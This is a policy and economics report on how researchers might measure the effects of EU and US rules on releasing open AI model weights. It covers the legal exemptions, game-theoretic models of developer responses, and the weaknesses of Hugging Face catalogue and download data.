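# Measuring the effects of rules on releasing AI model weights

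## The rules, and why their effects are hard to observe

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and modify it. Many leading companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France, publish them. They usually do so on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, with a documentation page called a model card. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data.

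Lawmakers have treated models with published weights differently. The European Union lightens the duties of most developers who publish weights. California's legislature passed a bill that would have held the largest open-weight models to the same safety duties as their closed counterparts, but the governor vetoed it. People on every side predict that a rule will stop developers from publishing, get them to document their models properly, or make misuse rarer. These are empirical claims, and so far there has been very little compliance to test them against.

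### Why publication is permanent

A downloaded model runs without any connection to the developer, who receives no record of what it does and cannot switch it off. If the developer deletes the original page, new users lose one source, but everyone who already has the file can keep using it and pass it on. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, compared Chinese open-weight models with Huawei's network equipment and judged the models much harder to trace. Someone can download a model once, rename it and build it into products without disclosing where it came from. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. The committees estimated that doing this to a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu would cost a few thousand dollars of computing.

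A rule can change which model weights a developer releases next, but it cannot affect those already released. If a law ended all new releases tomorrow, people would keep using the old models much as they did before. Researchers who looked for a quick fall in use or misuse would probably find none, even if developers complied fully.

### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes roughly that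 much compute.

A company that places such a model on the EU market is its "provider". Offering a download counts, even from abroad. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* gives providers four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, ready for the authorities on request;
- give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems;
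- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a training-data summary, a public account of the content used for training, on an official template.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

The open-source exemption removes the requirements for technical documentation, information for downstream providers and a representative. Developers must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that these two requirements remain because an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the data behind a model or how the developer dealt with copyright.

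To qualify for the exemption, a developer must meet conditions on licensing, charging and publication. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, though it may require credit to the original developer and include proportionate safety restrictions. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires companies above a certain number of users to sign a separate agreement. The developer may sell optional support, but may not charge for commercial use or offer the model solely through a paid or advertising-funded website. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of integrating it, so even an exempt developer has a legal reason to write a decent model card. The guidelines are the European Commission's own reading of the Act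 and are not binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Open-weight and exempt are therefore different categories, and a study that treats them as the same will misclassify some models. Meta's Llama licences have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. On the Commission's reading, that requirement is enough to lose the exemption, even though anyone can download the weights. The set of exempt models may also be changing. The House Homeland Security Committee found that new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that adopts such terms takes on the full documentation duties in Europe, even if the model stays the same.

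The exemption also does not apply to systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it, and may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must meet all the ordinary duties plus those for risk assessment, model evaluations, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty fits open weights badly because it partly requires the provider to prevent theft of the weights, which the provider is making public.

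Most of what people upload to Hugging Face falls outside the Act's duties. Many uploads are small models or adaptations of someone else's. A person who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data) becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's compute, and even then the duties cover only the modification. A raw count of uploads could therefore rise or fall for years without showing anything about the law's effects.

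### Dates, amendments and enforcement

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the start of the duties on general-purpose models. Nobody could fine a provider for ignoring these duties in the first year, because the chapter on these models applied from August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", the article on fines (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so an older model can lack a training-data summary in December 2026 without its provider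 breaking any rule.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems (those used in areas such as hiring or medical devices) to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the rules for open models. The European Commission marks amended passages in its consolidated text, and Article 53 has no such mark. None of the eight changes in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) affects the exemption, and the longer list in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, shows that the model duties continue to apply. The package did widen the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. The fines on model providers come from the original Act.

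The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests, and called them a preliminary step before any formal investigation. By late November, the Commission had sent follow-up questions about safety incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In the same weeks, several civil society groups were urging EU leaders to take stronger enforcement action, up to fines and removal from the market.

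Outside researchers also cannot see much of the pressure that regulators put on developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with the makers of the most advanced models as the AI Office's preferred tool, with formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. If a developer rewrites its documentation after such a dialogue, an outside researcher can see the new document but cannot tell when the dialogue that prompted it took place. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order could remove the model from its official download page but could do little about existing copies.

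### The American rules

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that both used more than 10^26 FLOP in training and cost more than $100 million in computing, so it was aimed at a handful of companies. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety and security protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, test before release whether it could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

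SB 1047 had no exemption for open weights. Its shutdown duty had been narrowed to copies under the developer's control, which answered the objection that developers can't shut down copies other people have downloaded. The duty of care was a harder problem because it extended to modified versions of the model. Responsibility would have passed to a modifier only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning. Otherwise, a developer who published weights would have had to answer for safeguards that others could remove. Critics predicted that companies would stop publishing their largest models, while supporters replied that almost all open development fell below the thresholds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so neither prediction could be tested, and the bill is now useful mainly as a source of data on what people expected.

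Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold and drops most of what had alarmed open-weight developers. Companies that train models above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models or to have them audited by outsiders, and it treats open and closed releases alike.

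The federal government came closest to regulating weights directly in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's "AI diffusion" rule required a licence for many exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It did not cover published weights or closed models weaker than the best open ones, so it would have covered fewer closed models each time a stronger open model was released. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

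As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law on publishing weights, though bills on advanced AI are pending. Federal policy has mostly favoured openness. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, advised monitoring open weights without restricting them, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish more. The newest proposals concern the people who download weights. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee grouped its recommendations on Chinese models under headings such as "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running". Such measures could change which models American companies use without restricting what developers publish.

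### Four regulatory states

The stage a rule reached strongly affects what a researcher can learn from it, so the table sorts the cases by stage. The AI Act appears in several rows because its status varies with the duty, the model and the date.

| State | Rules and models | What there is to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Never enacted | SB 1047 | Expectations, and preparations made while the bill was alive |
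| In force but exempting | The AI Act's documentation duties, for models that qualify for the open-source exemption; the US export rule of January 2025, for published weights | Whether developers choose licences or training compute so as to stay exempt |
| In force but unenforced | The AI Act's copyright policy and training-data summary, from August 2025 to August 2026 | How many developers comply without the threat of a fine |
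| Enforced | The AI Act's model duties since August 2026, so far through questions to companies | How developers respond to an authority that can punish them |

SB 53 belongs with the unenforced rules until California's attorney general brings a case under it. The bottom row has almost no entries for open weights. In the most forceful American intervention so far, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models, but both were closed.

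Confusing these states leads to bad inferences. If someone found that openly licensed models had no better documentation in 2026 than in 2024, that would not be evidence that documentation duties fail, because the Act exempted those models from the duties. But if a model released in, say, October 2025 has no training-data summary, the developer ignored a duty that did apply, at a time when it could not be fined for doing so. That is evidence about compliance without penalties, and it would be rash to assume that the developer will behave the same way now that fines are possible.

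### Four kinds of effect

"Does the rule work?" runs together at least four questions, each of which needs its own data.

A rule may change whether a developer releases a model's weights, when it releases them, how large the model is and which licence it uses. If a company responds by switching from an open licence to a restrictive one, a count of downloadable models will not show the change.

*Documentation.* A rule may change what developers disclose about training data, testing and limitations. More disclosure is not always more useful, because a summary may complete every field in the template and still give a copyright holder nothing they can use.

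A rule may change who downloads the models and what they build with them. European companies might switch to a model with better documentation, or to a closed model. Developers see little of this because others can copy published weights and run them on their own computers.

*Harm.* A rule may change how often people use open weights for fraud, hacking or worse, and how much damage they do. This effect motivates most of the safety rules, but it is the least directly measured. To prevent an attack, a legal duty must first produce all the other effects, any of which may fail to occur.

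Evidence that a rule had one good effect is weak evidence that it had another. A rule could improve the documentation of every released model without preventing any harm. It could also sharply reduce releases without reducing harm, if the people who cause the harm are satisfied with older models.

### What a causal comparison needs

A rule's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe what would have happened, called the counterfactual, so every method for measuring a rule's effect must estimate it.

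In an invented example, a country starts requiring safety tests before anyone publishes model weights. Its developers published 40 open-weight models in the year before the rule and 30 in the year after. The rule may not explain the whole drop of ten, because something else, such as higher training costs everywhere, could also have reduced releases. To check, a researcher looks at a comparison group of similar developers in a country without the rule, whose releases fell from 40 to 36. If the regulated developers would have followed the same path without the rule, their counterfactual is 36 releases, and the rule reduced releases by six.

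That estimate can still be wrong because of anticipation, which is a response to a rule before it takes effect. Developers knew the rule was coming, so suppose they rushed out two models in the last month before it began. Without the rush, the count would have gone from 38 to 32, a drop of six, of which four match the general trend. The rule then prevented two releases and only moved two others earlier. Each rushed model distorts the comparison twice, because it adds one to the "before" count and takes one from the "after" count.

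The rule may also have affected the comparison group, even though it does not cover those developers. This is called spillover. If two of the group's 36 releases came from developers filling a gap the rule left in the market, the group would have published 34 without the rule, and the loss in the regulated country would be four releases instead of six. Spillover can also reduce the comparison group's releases. If three developers abroad each held back a model because they expected a similar law in their own country, the group would otherwise have published 39, and the true loss would be nine.

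The AI Act makes each of these problems worse than in the example. Finding a comparison group is the hardest of them. Hugging Face offers the same file to the whole world, so a laboratory in Hangzhou or Seattle that publishes there is on the EU market and has the same duties as one in Paris. A researcher could compare exempt models with non-exempt ones, but developers choose their own licences, and those who choose permissive ones probably differ from the rest in other ways.

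Companies knew the Act's timetable throughout the two years between its entry into force and the first possible fine, so their anticipatory responses have no clear start date. The Act's effects also spread almost automatically beyond Europe. People outside Europe can read a training-data summary written to comply with the Act, and a developer that withholds a model because of European law withholds it from everyone, unless it takes the extra step of blocking only European users.

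What would happen without the rules also keeps changing. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it does so in 2027, the supply of strong open-weight models could fall just as the last European deadline arrives, and a simple before-and-after comparison would make the drop look like an effect of the AI Act.

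## Formal models of how developers respond to an openness rule

Before there is any compliance to observe, researchers can work out a profit-seeking developer's best response to a rule. Several have done this with game-theoretic models, which specify a set of players, their choices and their payoffs. These models can't show that a real rule had an effect, but they can help researchers identify which changes to look for and which developers should make them first.

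*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents the game closest to the European exemption. In this game, a developer can avoid a regulatory cost by making its model open enough.

### A game with an openness threshold

A developer owns a general-purpose model with performance α₀. A second company, the fine-tuner, can adapt the model to a particular use and raise its performance to α₁. The finished product earns revenue equal to α₁. Before the companies act, a regulator announces an openness threshold θ and a penalty p for offering a model that falls below it. The game then has three steps:

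1. The companies bargain over δ, the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model.
2. The developer chooses an openness level ω between 0 and 1. A fully open model has ω = 1, a model that customers can reach only through the developer's own service has ω close to 0, and ω = 0 means no release.
3. The fine-tuner decides whether to adopt the model and how much to improve it.

The developer's payoff is:

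U_G = (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − (p if ω < θ)

The first term is income. As the model becomes more open, the developer gives up its share δ and instead receives ε, a smaller reward that represents reputation. The term α₀ω is the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which rises with performance and openness. Running the model costs c per unit of performance, and the developer pays this cost for the closed part.

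The fine-tuner's payoff is:

U_D = (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

The firm that improves the developer's model keeps the revenue that the developer does not take. It pays to make its improvements and to run the open part of the model. Larger improvements cost more, but improvements cost less when the model is more open.

The "penalty" is the cost of the duties that apply to closed models but not to open ones, and every closed developer pays it. In Europe, it corresponds to the duties that the open-source exemption removes, not to the AI Act's fines for breaking the law.

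In the game with no rule, the developer of a strong model usually keeps it closed because it earns well without anyone's improvements. The developer of a weak model may open it partway so that the fine-tuner can afford to improve it. Real releases roughly fit this pattern. Qiu and colleagues show that more capable models tend to have more closed components. However, their data list Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 as closed, even though anyone can download the weights of both. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, also found that companies are less likely to open a model the further it outperforms its rivals. These findings support what the game predicts without a rule, but they don't show how developers respond to θ and p.

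### The penalty that makes opening worthwhile

Suppose the developer compares two options, keeping the model closed (ω close to 0) or opening it exactly to the threshold (ω = θ). The closed model pays δα₁ − cα₁ − p. The open one pays (εθ + δ(1 − θ))α₁ − α₀θ − cα₁(1 − θ). Setting the two equal and cancelling what appears on both sides gives the penalty at which the developer is indifferent:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

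A developer that opens its model to level θ loses θδα₁ in shared revenue and pays θα₀ in release costs, but gains θεα₁ in reputation and saves θcα₁ in running costs. For the developer to comply, the penalty must be at least as large as the net loss.

One example is a developer with half the revenue (δ = 0.5), a model that performs equally well before and after fine-tuning (α₀ = α₁ = 1), a reputational reward of ε = 0.15 and running costs of c = 0.01. If the threshold is θ = 0.5, the formula gives a penalty of 0.5 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.15 − 0.01) = 0.67. The developer prefers a closed model to an open one if the actual penalty is lower than this.

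The derivation assumes that final performance α₁ is the same whether the model is open or closed. This contradicts the rest of the game, in which a fine-tuner improves an open model more than a closed one. If α₁ can differ between the two cases, it rises to about 1.19 in the open case, and the required penalty falls to about 0.61.

A bigger problem with the example is that, at a penalty of 0.67, the developer loses 0.18 whether it opens the model or keeps it closed, but loses nothing by withdrawing it. If the revenue split stays at one half, the developer withdraws the model once the penalty passes 0.49 and never opens it. It opens the model only if the companies renegotiate. If the fine-tuner conceded all the closed-model revenue (δ = 1), the developer would open the model at a penalty of about 0.85 and still earn 0.14. A regulator therefore can't use the formula alone to decide how large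 a penalty to set.

The required penalty grows with the model's performance. Multiplying both performance values by five raises the penalty from 0.67 to 3.35. Documentation probably doesn't cost five times as much for a model five times as capable, so Europe's exemption should influence developers of weaker models most. It should have no influence on developers of systemic-risk models, because opening those models saves them nothing.

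### Four outcomes and the traces they would leave

If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer stays closed and pays. Qiu and colleagues call this deadweight loss because the model is no more open and both companies earn less, since the bargain also shifts revenue away from the fine-tuner. A researcher would see unchanged licences, higher compliance spending and worse terms for downstream customers. This is probably not pure loss, because under the AI Act the money pays for documentation that authorities and customers can use, which the game doesn't count as a benefit.

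A rule can also make both the developer and the fine-tuner better off if the model is weak. In one of the paper's cases (α₀ = 0.1, c = 0.05, ε = 0.1), the developer keeps the model closed without a rule and earns 0.048. With a threshold of θ = 0.6 and a penalty of p = 0.05, it opens the model to the threshold. Final performance rises from 0.10 to 0.27, the developer's payoff rises to 0.058, and the fine-tuner's more than doubles. The companies can't reach this deal without the rule because it gives the developer 97% of closed-model revenue, and with that share the developer would earn 0.092 by keeping the model closed. The penalty cuts this to 0.042, less than it earns by opening, so its promise to open becomes credible. If this happened in practice, developers of weak models would switch from paid access to open licences, and then adaptations would improve and the developers' own earnings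 would rise. The earnings would be hard to observe because few companies report income by model.

With a stronger model (α₀ = 1), there is a region where opening helps only the fine-tuner. Performance and the fine-tuner's payoff rise, but the developer loses licensing revenue. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with Meta's Llama, from which outsiders made the derivatives Vicuna and Alpaca. No rule pushed Meta to publish Llama, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test the effect of regulation. A proper test would check whether, after a rule, derivatives become more numerous and better while income from access to the original falls. Counting derivatives would still miss some beneficiaries. *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), which presents the earlier game that this one extends, includes "free-riders", companies that adopt a model without improving it.

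When the threshold and the penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws. For open weights, withdrawal would mean a release that excludes users in the regulated market, a late release or no release. Qiu and colleagues give an exact boundary for withdrawal, ω > (1 − δ)/(c − δ), but their derivation divides by a negative number without reversing the inequality. Whenever δ exceeds c, the boundary is below zero and every released model would count as withdrawn. Their simpler condition, that the developer withdraws when every option has a negative payoff, still holds.

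The sharpest prediction is that developers who change course move exactly to the threshold θ, since further openness costs them more and doesn't reduce the penalty. In Europe they should meet the legal definition of open source and stop there, for instance by deleting a clause that disqualifies their licence while disclosing nothing extra about training data. Almost-open licences should become rarer, because a developer just below θ bears most of the costs of openness and still pays the penalty. The House Homeland Security Committee found restrictive terms in new Chinese licences, which is a move away from openness. This suggests the exemption is worth little to those developers, though they may not have considered Europe at all.

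### Openness as a single number

Qiu and colleagues represent openness as a single score, which they acknowledge is an abstraction. *Unbundling AI Openness* describes models that combine open weights with closed training data, or transparent documentation with restricted deployment. The European definition is also a checklist, so a developer can do well on most items and still fail to meet it.

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) measures openness with such a score. It rates 95 open models from five companies on weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and inference, giving each item 0, 0.5 or 1 and taking the average. All the models received full marks for weights. If a developer replaced a standard open-source licence with a restrictive commercial one, it would lose half a point, and if it also disclosed some training data for the first time, it would gain half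 a point. Its average would stay the same, but it might lose the European exemption. Tests for clustering at legal limits should therefore use the separate legal conditions, because the predicted clustering might not appear in an average score even if every developer behaved as the game predicts.

### Rivals, later models and a moving rule

The game has only two companies, so the developer never has to worry about helping a competitor. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) allow any number of developers, each of which cares how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival. A developer gains from opening its model when the help it receives from the wider community exceeds the boost it gives that rival. If every other developer is closed, those furthest behind have the strongest reason to open, because the leaders learn little from them. Mladenovic and colleagues object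 that the AI Act's exemptions don't depend on a developer's position in the race.

Their argument implies that a subsidy or exemption should first persuade developers some way behind the frontier to release their weights. But those developers are the most likely to release weights even without the rule, so finding many of them among those who do wouldn't show that the rule had an effect. A researcher would need to show that they released weights at a higher rate once the rule took effect.

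Developers may also open a model today because doing so helps them build the next one. Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate costs, and that companies make up the rest by learning from the people who build on their models. If so, a modest compliance saving would change few decisions. The estimate is fragile, though. Jamison and Yu calibrate the costs by assuming that each adopter is worth 2.5 units to the developer, but their next step estimates that value at 0.03. Repeating the procedure to reconcile the two numbers was numerically unstable. Their sample also contains no closed models, so it leaves out the companies whose decisions an openness rule would need to change.

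The regulator in these games sets a rule only once. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), the regulator chooses the rules of a market again after each new AI model appears. A company can then profit from releasing a model that nobody uses, because the regulator changes the rules to guard against the model's possible use and the new rules favour that company. Download counts would not detect this effect. Across more than 50,000 simulated comparisons, the old rules were no longer the best choice after 43% to 53% of releases.

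### When a developer can answer with its price

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the developer can stay closed and pay. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a law that requires openness and leaves the developer free to change only its prices. According to Qiu and colleagues, a 2024 version of the paper found that intermediate openness could leave developers, fine-tuners and consumers all worse off than no openness, because early fine-tuners held back their effort to outcompete later ones. The current version has a different mechanism and main result.

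The formal model covers two periods. In the first, a single developer is in the market and chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness. A customer adapts its AI model into an application. In the second, a rival developer arrives with a low fee. Openness makes the first developer's model easier to adapt, but the published information also helps the customer adapt the rival's. The customer's experience with the first model is a reason to stay, because it is useful only with that model. The customer stays if kQ₁ ≥ η₁, where k is the strength of this experience effect, Q₁ is the effort already spent on fine-tuning and η₁ is the first developer's openness.

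When k is small, the developer opens its model fully, charges the high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. When k is intermediate, it restricts openness to keep the customer. When k is large, it can keep the customer with a low fee and a fairly open model. A full-openness mandate ensures that the customer leaves, so the developer has no reason to keep its fee low. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if the harm from the higher fee exceeds the benefit of the extra openness.

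In the values behind the paper's figures, the unregulated developer at k = 0.26 already chooses openness of 1.41 out of a possible 1.5, with a fee of 0.5. The mandate raises openness to 1.5 and the fee to 2.5. Fine-tuning effort in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1, and total welfare drops by about 3%. At k = 0.25, however, the same mandate raises welfare by about 6%. The mandate reduces welfare only when k is above roughly 0.257, and the analysis stops at k = 0.267. The trap is worth checking for, but it is a poor reason to oppose openness rules in general.

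People can download published weights for free, so the fee here is the price of the developer's own hosted service, such as Alibaba's for its Qwen models. A researcher studying a mandate should track those prices as well as releases. The theory applies less well to the AI Act's present duties because, as Xu and colleagues note, documents sent to authorities or customers need not help rivals as public disclosure does. To measure the experience effect, they also propose an experiment that gives application teams different amounts of practice with one model, then compares what it costs them to adapt that model and a competitor's to the same standard.

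### Harm to outsiders

The payoffs in Qiu and colleagues' game don't include harm to third parties. Qiu and colleagues treat openness and performance as generally good, and they list safety among the things they leave out. This omission affects the game's advice more than its predictions, because a developer that ignores harm to others would still behave as the game predicts, but the regulator might prefer an outcome the game counts as a loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, warns that small increases in risk can add up even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

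Adding safety to developers' payoffs in a model can produce new responses. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak safety requirement that applies only to fine-tuners can make products less safe than no requirement. The original developer cuts its own safety work because it knows the fine-tuners must make up the difference. Regulating both the developer and the fine-tuners avoids this in the paper's main example. To test for this effect, researchers could compare the safety testing of base models before and after a law puts duties on companies that use open models.

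*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) adds an attacker. The developer can release a model to everyone at once, give defenders access several rounds early, or withhold it throughout, and each round of delay carries a penalty. The game models the timing of release and includes no legal threshold for openness. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) is another welfare analysis of open-weight release, with an illustrative calibration. Forecasting with games like these would require estimates of how much harm a release adds and how much a delay prevents.

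## What data exist on model releases and their use

The games in the previous section predict changes in licences, releases and adaptations. Most public data on all three come from Hugging Face, including many figures published under other names. For instance, the OECD collects data for its statistics on open models through the platform's public interface, according to its methodological note *Hugging Face*. Those statistics therefore cannot be used as an independent check on other counts from the platform.

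### Catalogues of releases

Anyone can query Hugging Face's interface for a list of its public models. Each record gives the account that published the model, the creation date, recent downloads, and tags for things like licence, language and parent model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected 1.86 million of these records and used the parent tags to build family trees of models and their adaptations. Creation dates are reliable only from 2 March 2022, because the platform gave all older models that date. This doesn't hinder studies of the AI Act, which came later.

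The catalogue grows quickly. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2.67 million model repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) on 28 February 2026, and *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found 3.03 million created by 2 September. Most of them are rarely used. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. One release can also create dozens of entries, as Alibaba's 66-model Qwen3 family did. A researcher studying whether a rule stopped serious releases therefore needs a much shorter list.

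Filtering the list of models can make a rule appear to change the number of releases. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) dropped models that lacked a task tag or a usable configuration file, which removed 50.8% of those available in January 2025. The paper defends this as a quality filter, since tagged models averaged 2,168 downloads and untagged ones 168. That is reasonable for a study of how people reuse models. But if a documentation rule led developers to fill in missing tags, more models would pass the filter, and releases would appear to rise even if nobody had published anything new.

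Licence tags are an unreliable way to tell whether a model qualifies for the open-source exemption. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite earlier work that found only 37.8% of models declared a licence in machine-readable form. Laufer and colleagues found that adapted models tend to have more permissive licences than their parent models, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. Anyone deciding whether a model is exempt therefore has to read its licence and, for an adapted model, the parent's licence too.

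The developer's country is often missing as well. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) notes that the interface provides no data on users, so researchers cannot look up an individual developer's affiliation. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) assigned countries by hand in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, using the headquarters of organisations and leaving out individuals to protect their privacy. Hugging Face's spring review (2026) attributed about half of all downloads to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear base. A comparison of European and other developers would have to leave out these individuals and groups, though it could still cover the large companies.

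Hand-picked catalogues avoid much of this trouble. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* listed 817 open-weight models from 270 organisations in September 2026, with release dates, licences and downloads. It shows, for example, that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has a custom licence, while many other models have a standard one. However, the editors choose models they think matter, so the list provides little data on small developers, who may find compliance hardest.

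Hugging Face also has no record of models that their developers decided to keep closed. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a database that covers open and closed models and records how people can access each one. It also estimates training compute, which the legal thresholds depend on. One common method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (fragments of text) and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Even Epoch's most confident estimates can be wrong by a factor of about three, so the true figure could be 2.7 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Neither source will have a record of a model that a company trains but never announces, and a rule that deters releases would produce such cases.

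### Models that disappear

The interface lists only what is public on the day of the query. Developers delete models, make them private or "gate" them, which means users must accept conditions or share information before they get the files. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) studied 52,227 repositories, 95 of which became inaccessible during the study. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues needed about three weeks to collect data on 3.03 million models. When they requested each model's edit history, they could not get it for 66,389 models (2.2%) because the owners had deleted, gated or hidden them.

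In an invented example, developers publish 100 models in the year before a rule and 100 in the year after, and the rule has no effect on releases. A researcher takes a single snapshot at the end of the second year. By then, 20 of the older models and 5 of the newer ones are gone, because the older models have had more time to disappear. The snapshot shows 80 models from before the rule and 95 from after it, so the rule seems to have increased releases by 19%.

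Deletions can also hide a real effect. If the rule had cut releases from 100 to 84, and developers later deleted 20 of the older models and 4 of the newer ones, the snapshot would show 80 models from each year.

A comparison group solves the problem only if its developers delete models at the same rate as the regulated developers. Suppose that both groups release 100 models a year, and that the comparison group's snapshot again shows 80 for the earlier year and 95 for the later one. The regulated developers respond to the rule by taking down 15 more of their old models, so their snapshot shows 65 and 95. Releases then appear to have grown by 30 in the regulated group and by 15 in the comparison group. The difference-in-differences estimate would be 15 extra releases, even though the rule only made developers withdraw old models. This could happen under the AI Act, because providers have until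 August 2027 to make older models comply and may find it easier to delete them.

The remedy is to save dated snapshots and count every model at the same age, such as 30 days after publication. This works only for periods when someone saved snapshots.

### What a download count measures

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, a model's download count is the number of requests for one or more designated files in its repository, usually a small configuration file. This includes requests for information about a file that don't retrieve the file itself. A program that checks whether a model has changed can therefore add a "download" without transferring any weights.

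Much of this traffic is automatic. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose tests repeatedly load an old Meta model that hardly anyone uses otherwise. Coding agents now add to this automatic traffic. Hugging Face publishes monthly figures on which agents send requests through its software library. These figures are shares of agent traffic, not counts, so a researcher cannot use them to subtract agent requests from the total. In June 2026, more than a third of agent traffic was in the "unknown" category.

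Other errors make download counts understate use. A company may download a model once and run it on thousands of machines, and cloud services keep their own copies. People can also get weights elsewhere, for instance from ModelScope, a Chinese platform. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, acknowledge these gaps but argue that the broad trends hold despite them, since other measures of use move in the same direction. In its guide for researchers, Hugging Face similarly calls the counts "useful but imperfect" and less reliable for absolute comparisons. The counts are good enough to show that Qwen overtook Llama, but it is much harder to tell from them whether a rule reduced use by 5%, because a change in automated testing could easily produce a difference of that size.

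Hugging Face's all-time download counts can even fall, which produces negative figures when daily downloads are calculated by subtracting one day's total from the next. A user on the platform's forum posted daily readings in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. Between 8 and 13 June 2026, the all-time total for one Qwen model fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4%. Hugging Face staff called it a known issue.

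Hugging Face itself has better data. Its *Publisher Analytics* describes logs that give the time, country and anonymised user of every request, but an organisation can buy only the logs for its own models. If several developers shared their logs, researchers could check whether European downloads fell relative to others after August 2026. The country recorded would be that of the machine making the request, which may be a rented server far from the user, but the logs would still measure the Act's effect on use better than any data available to outsiders.

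### The longest download histories

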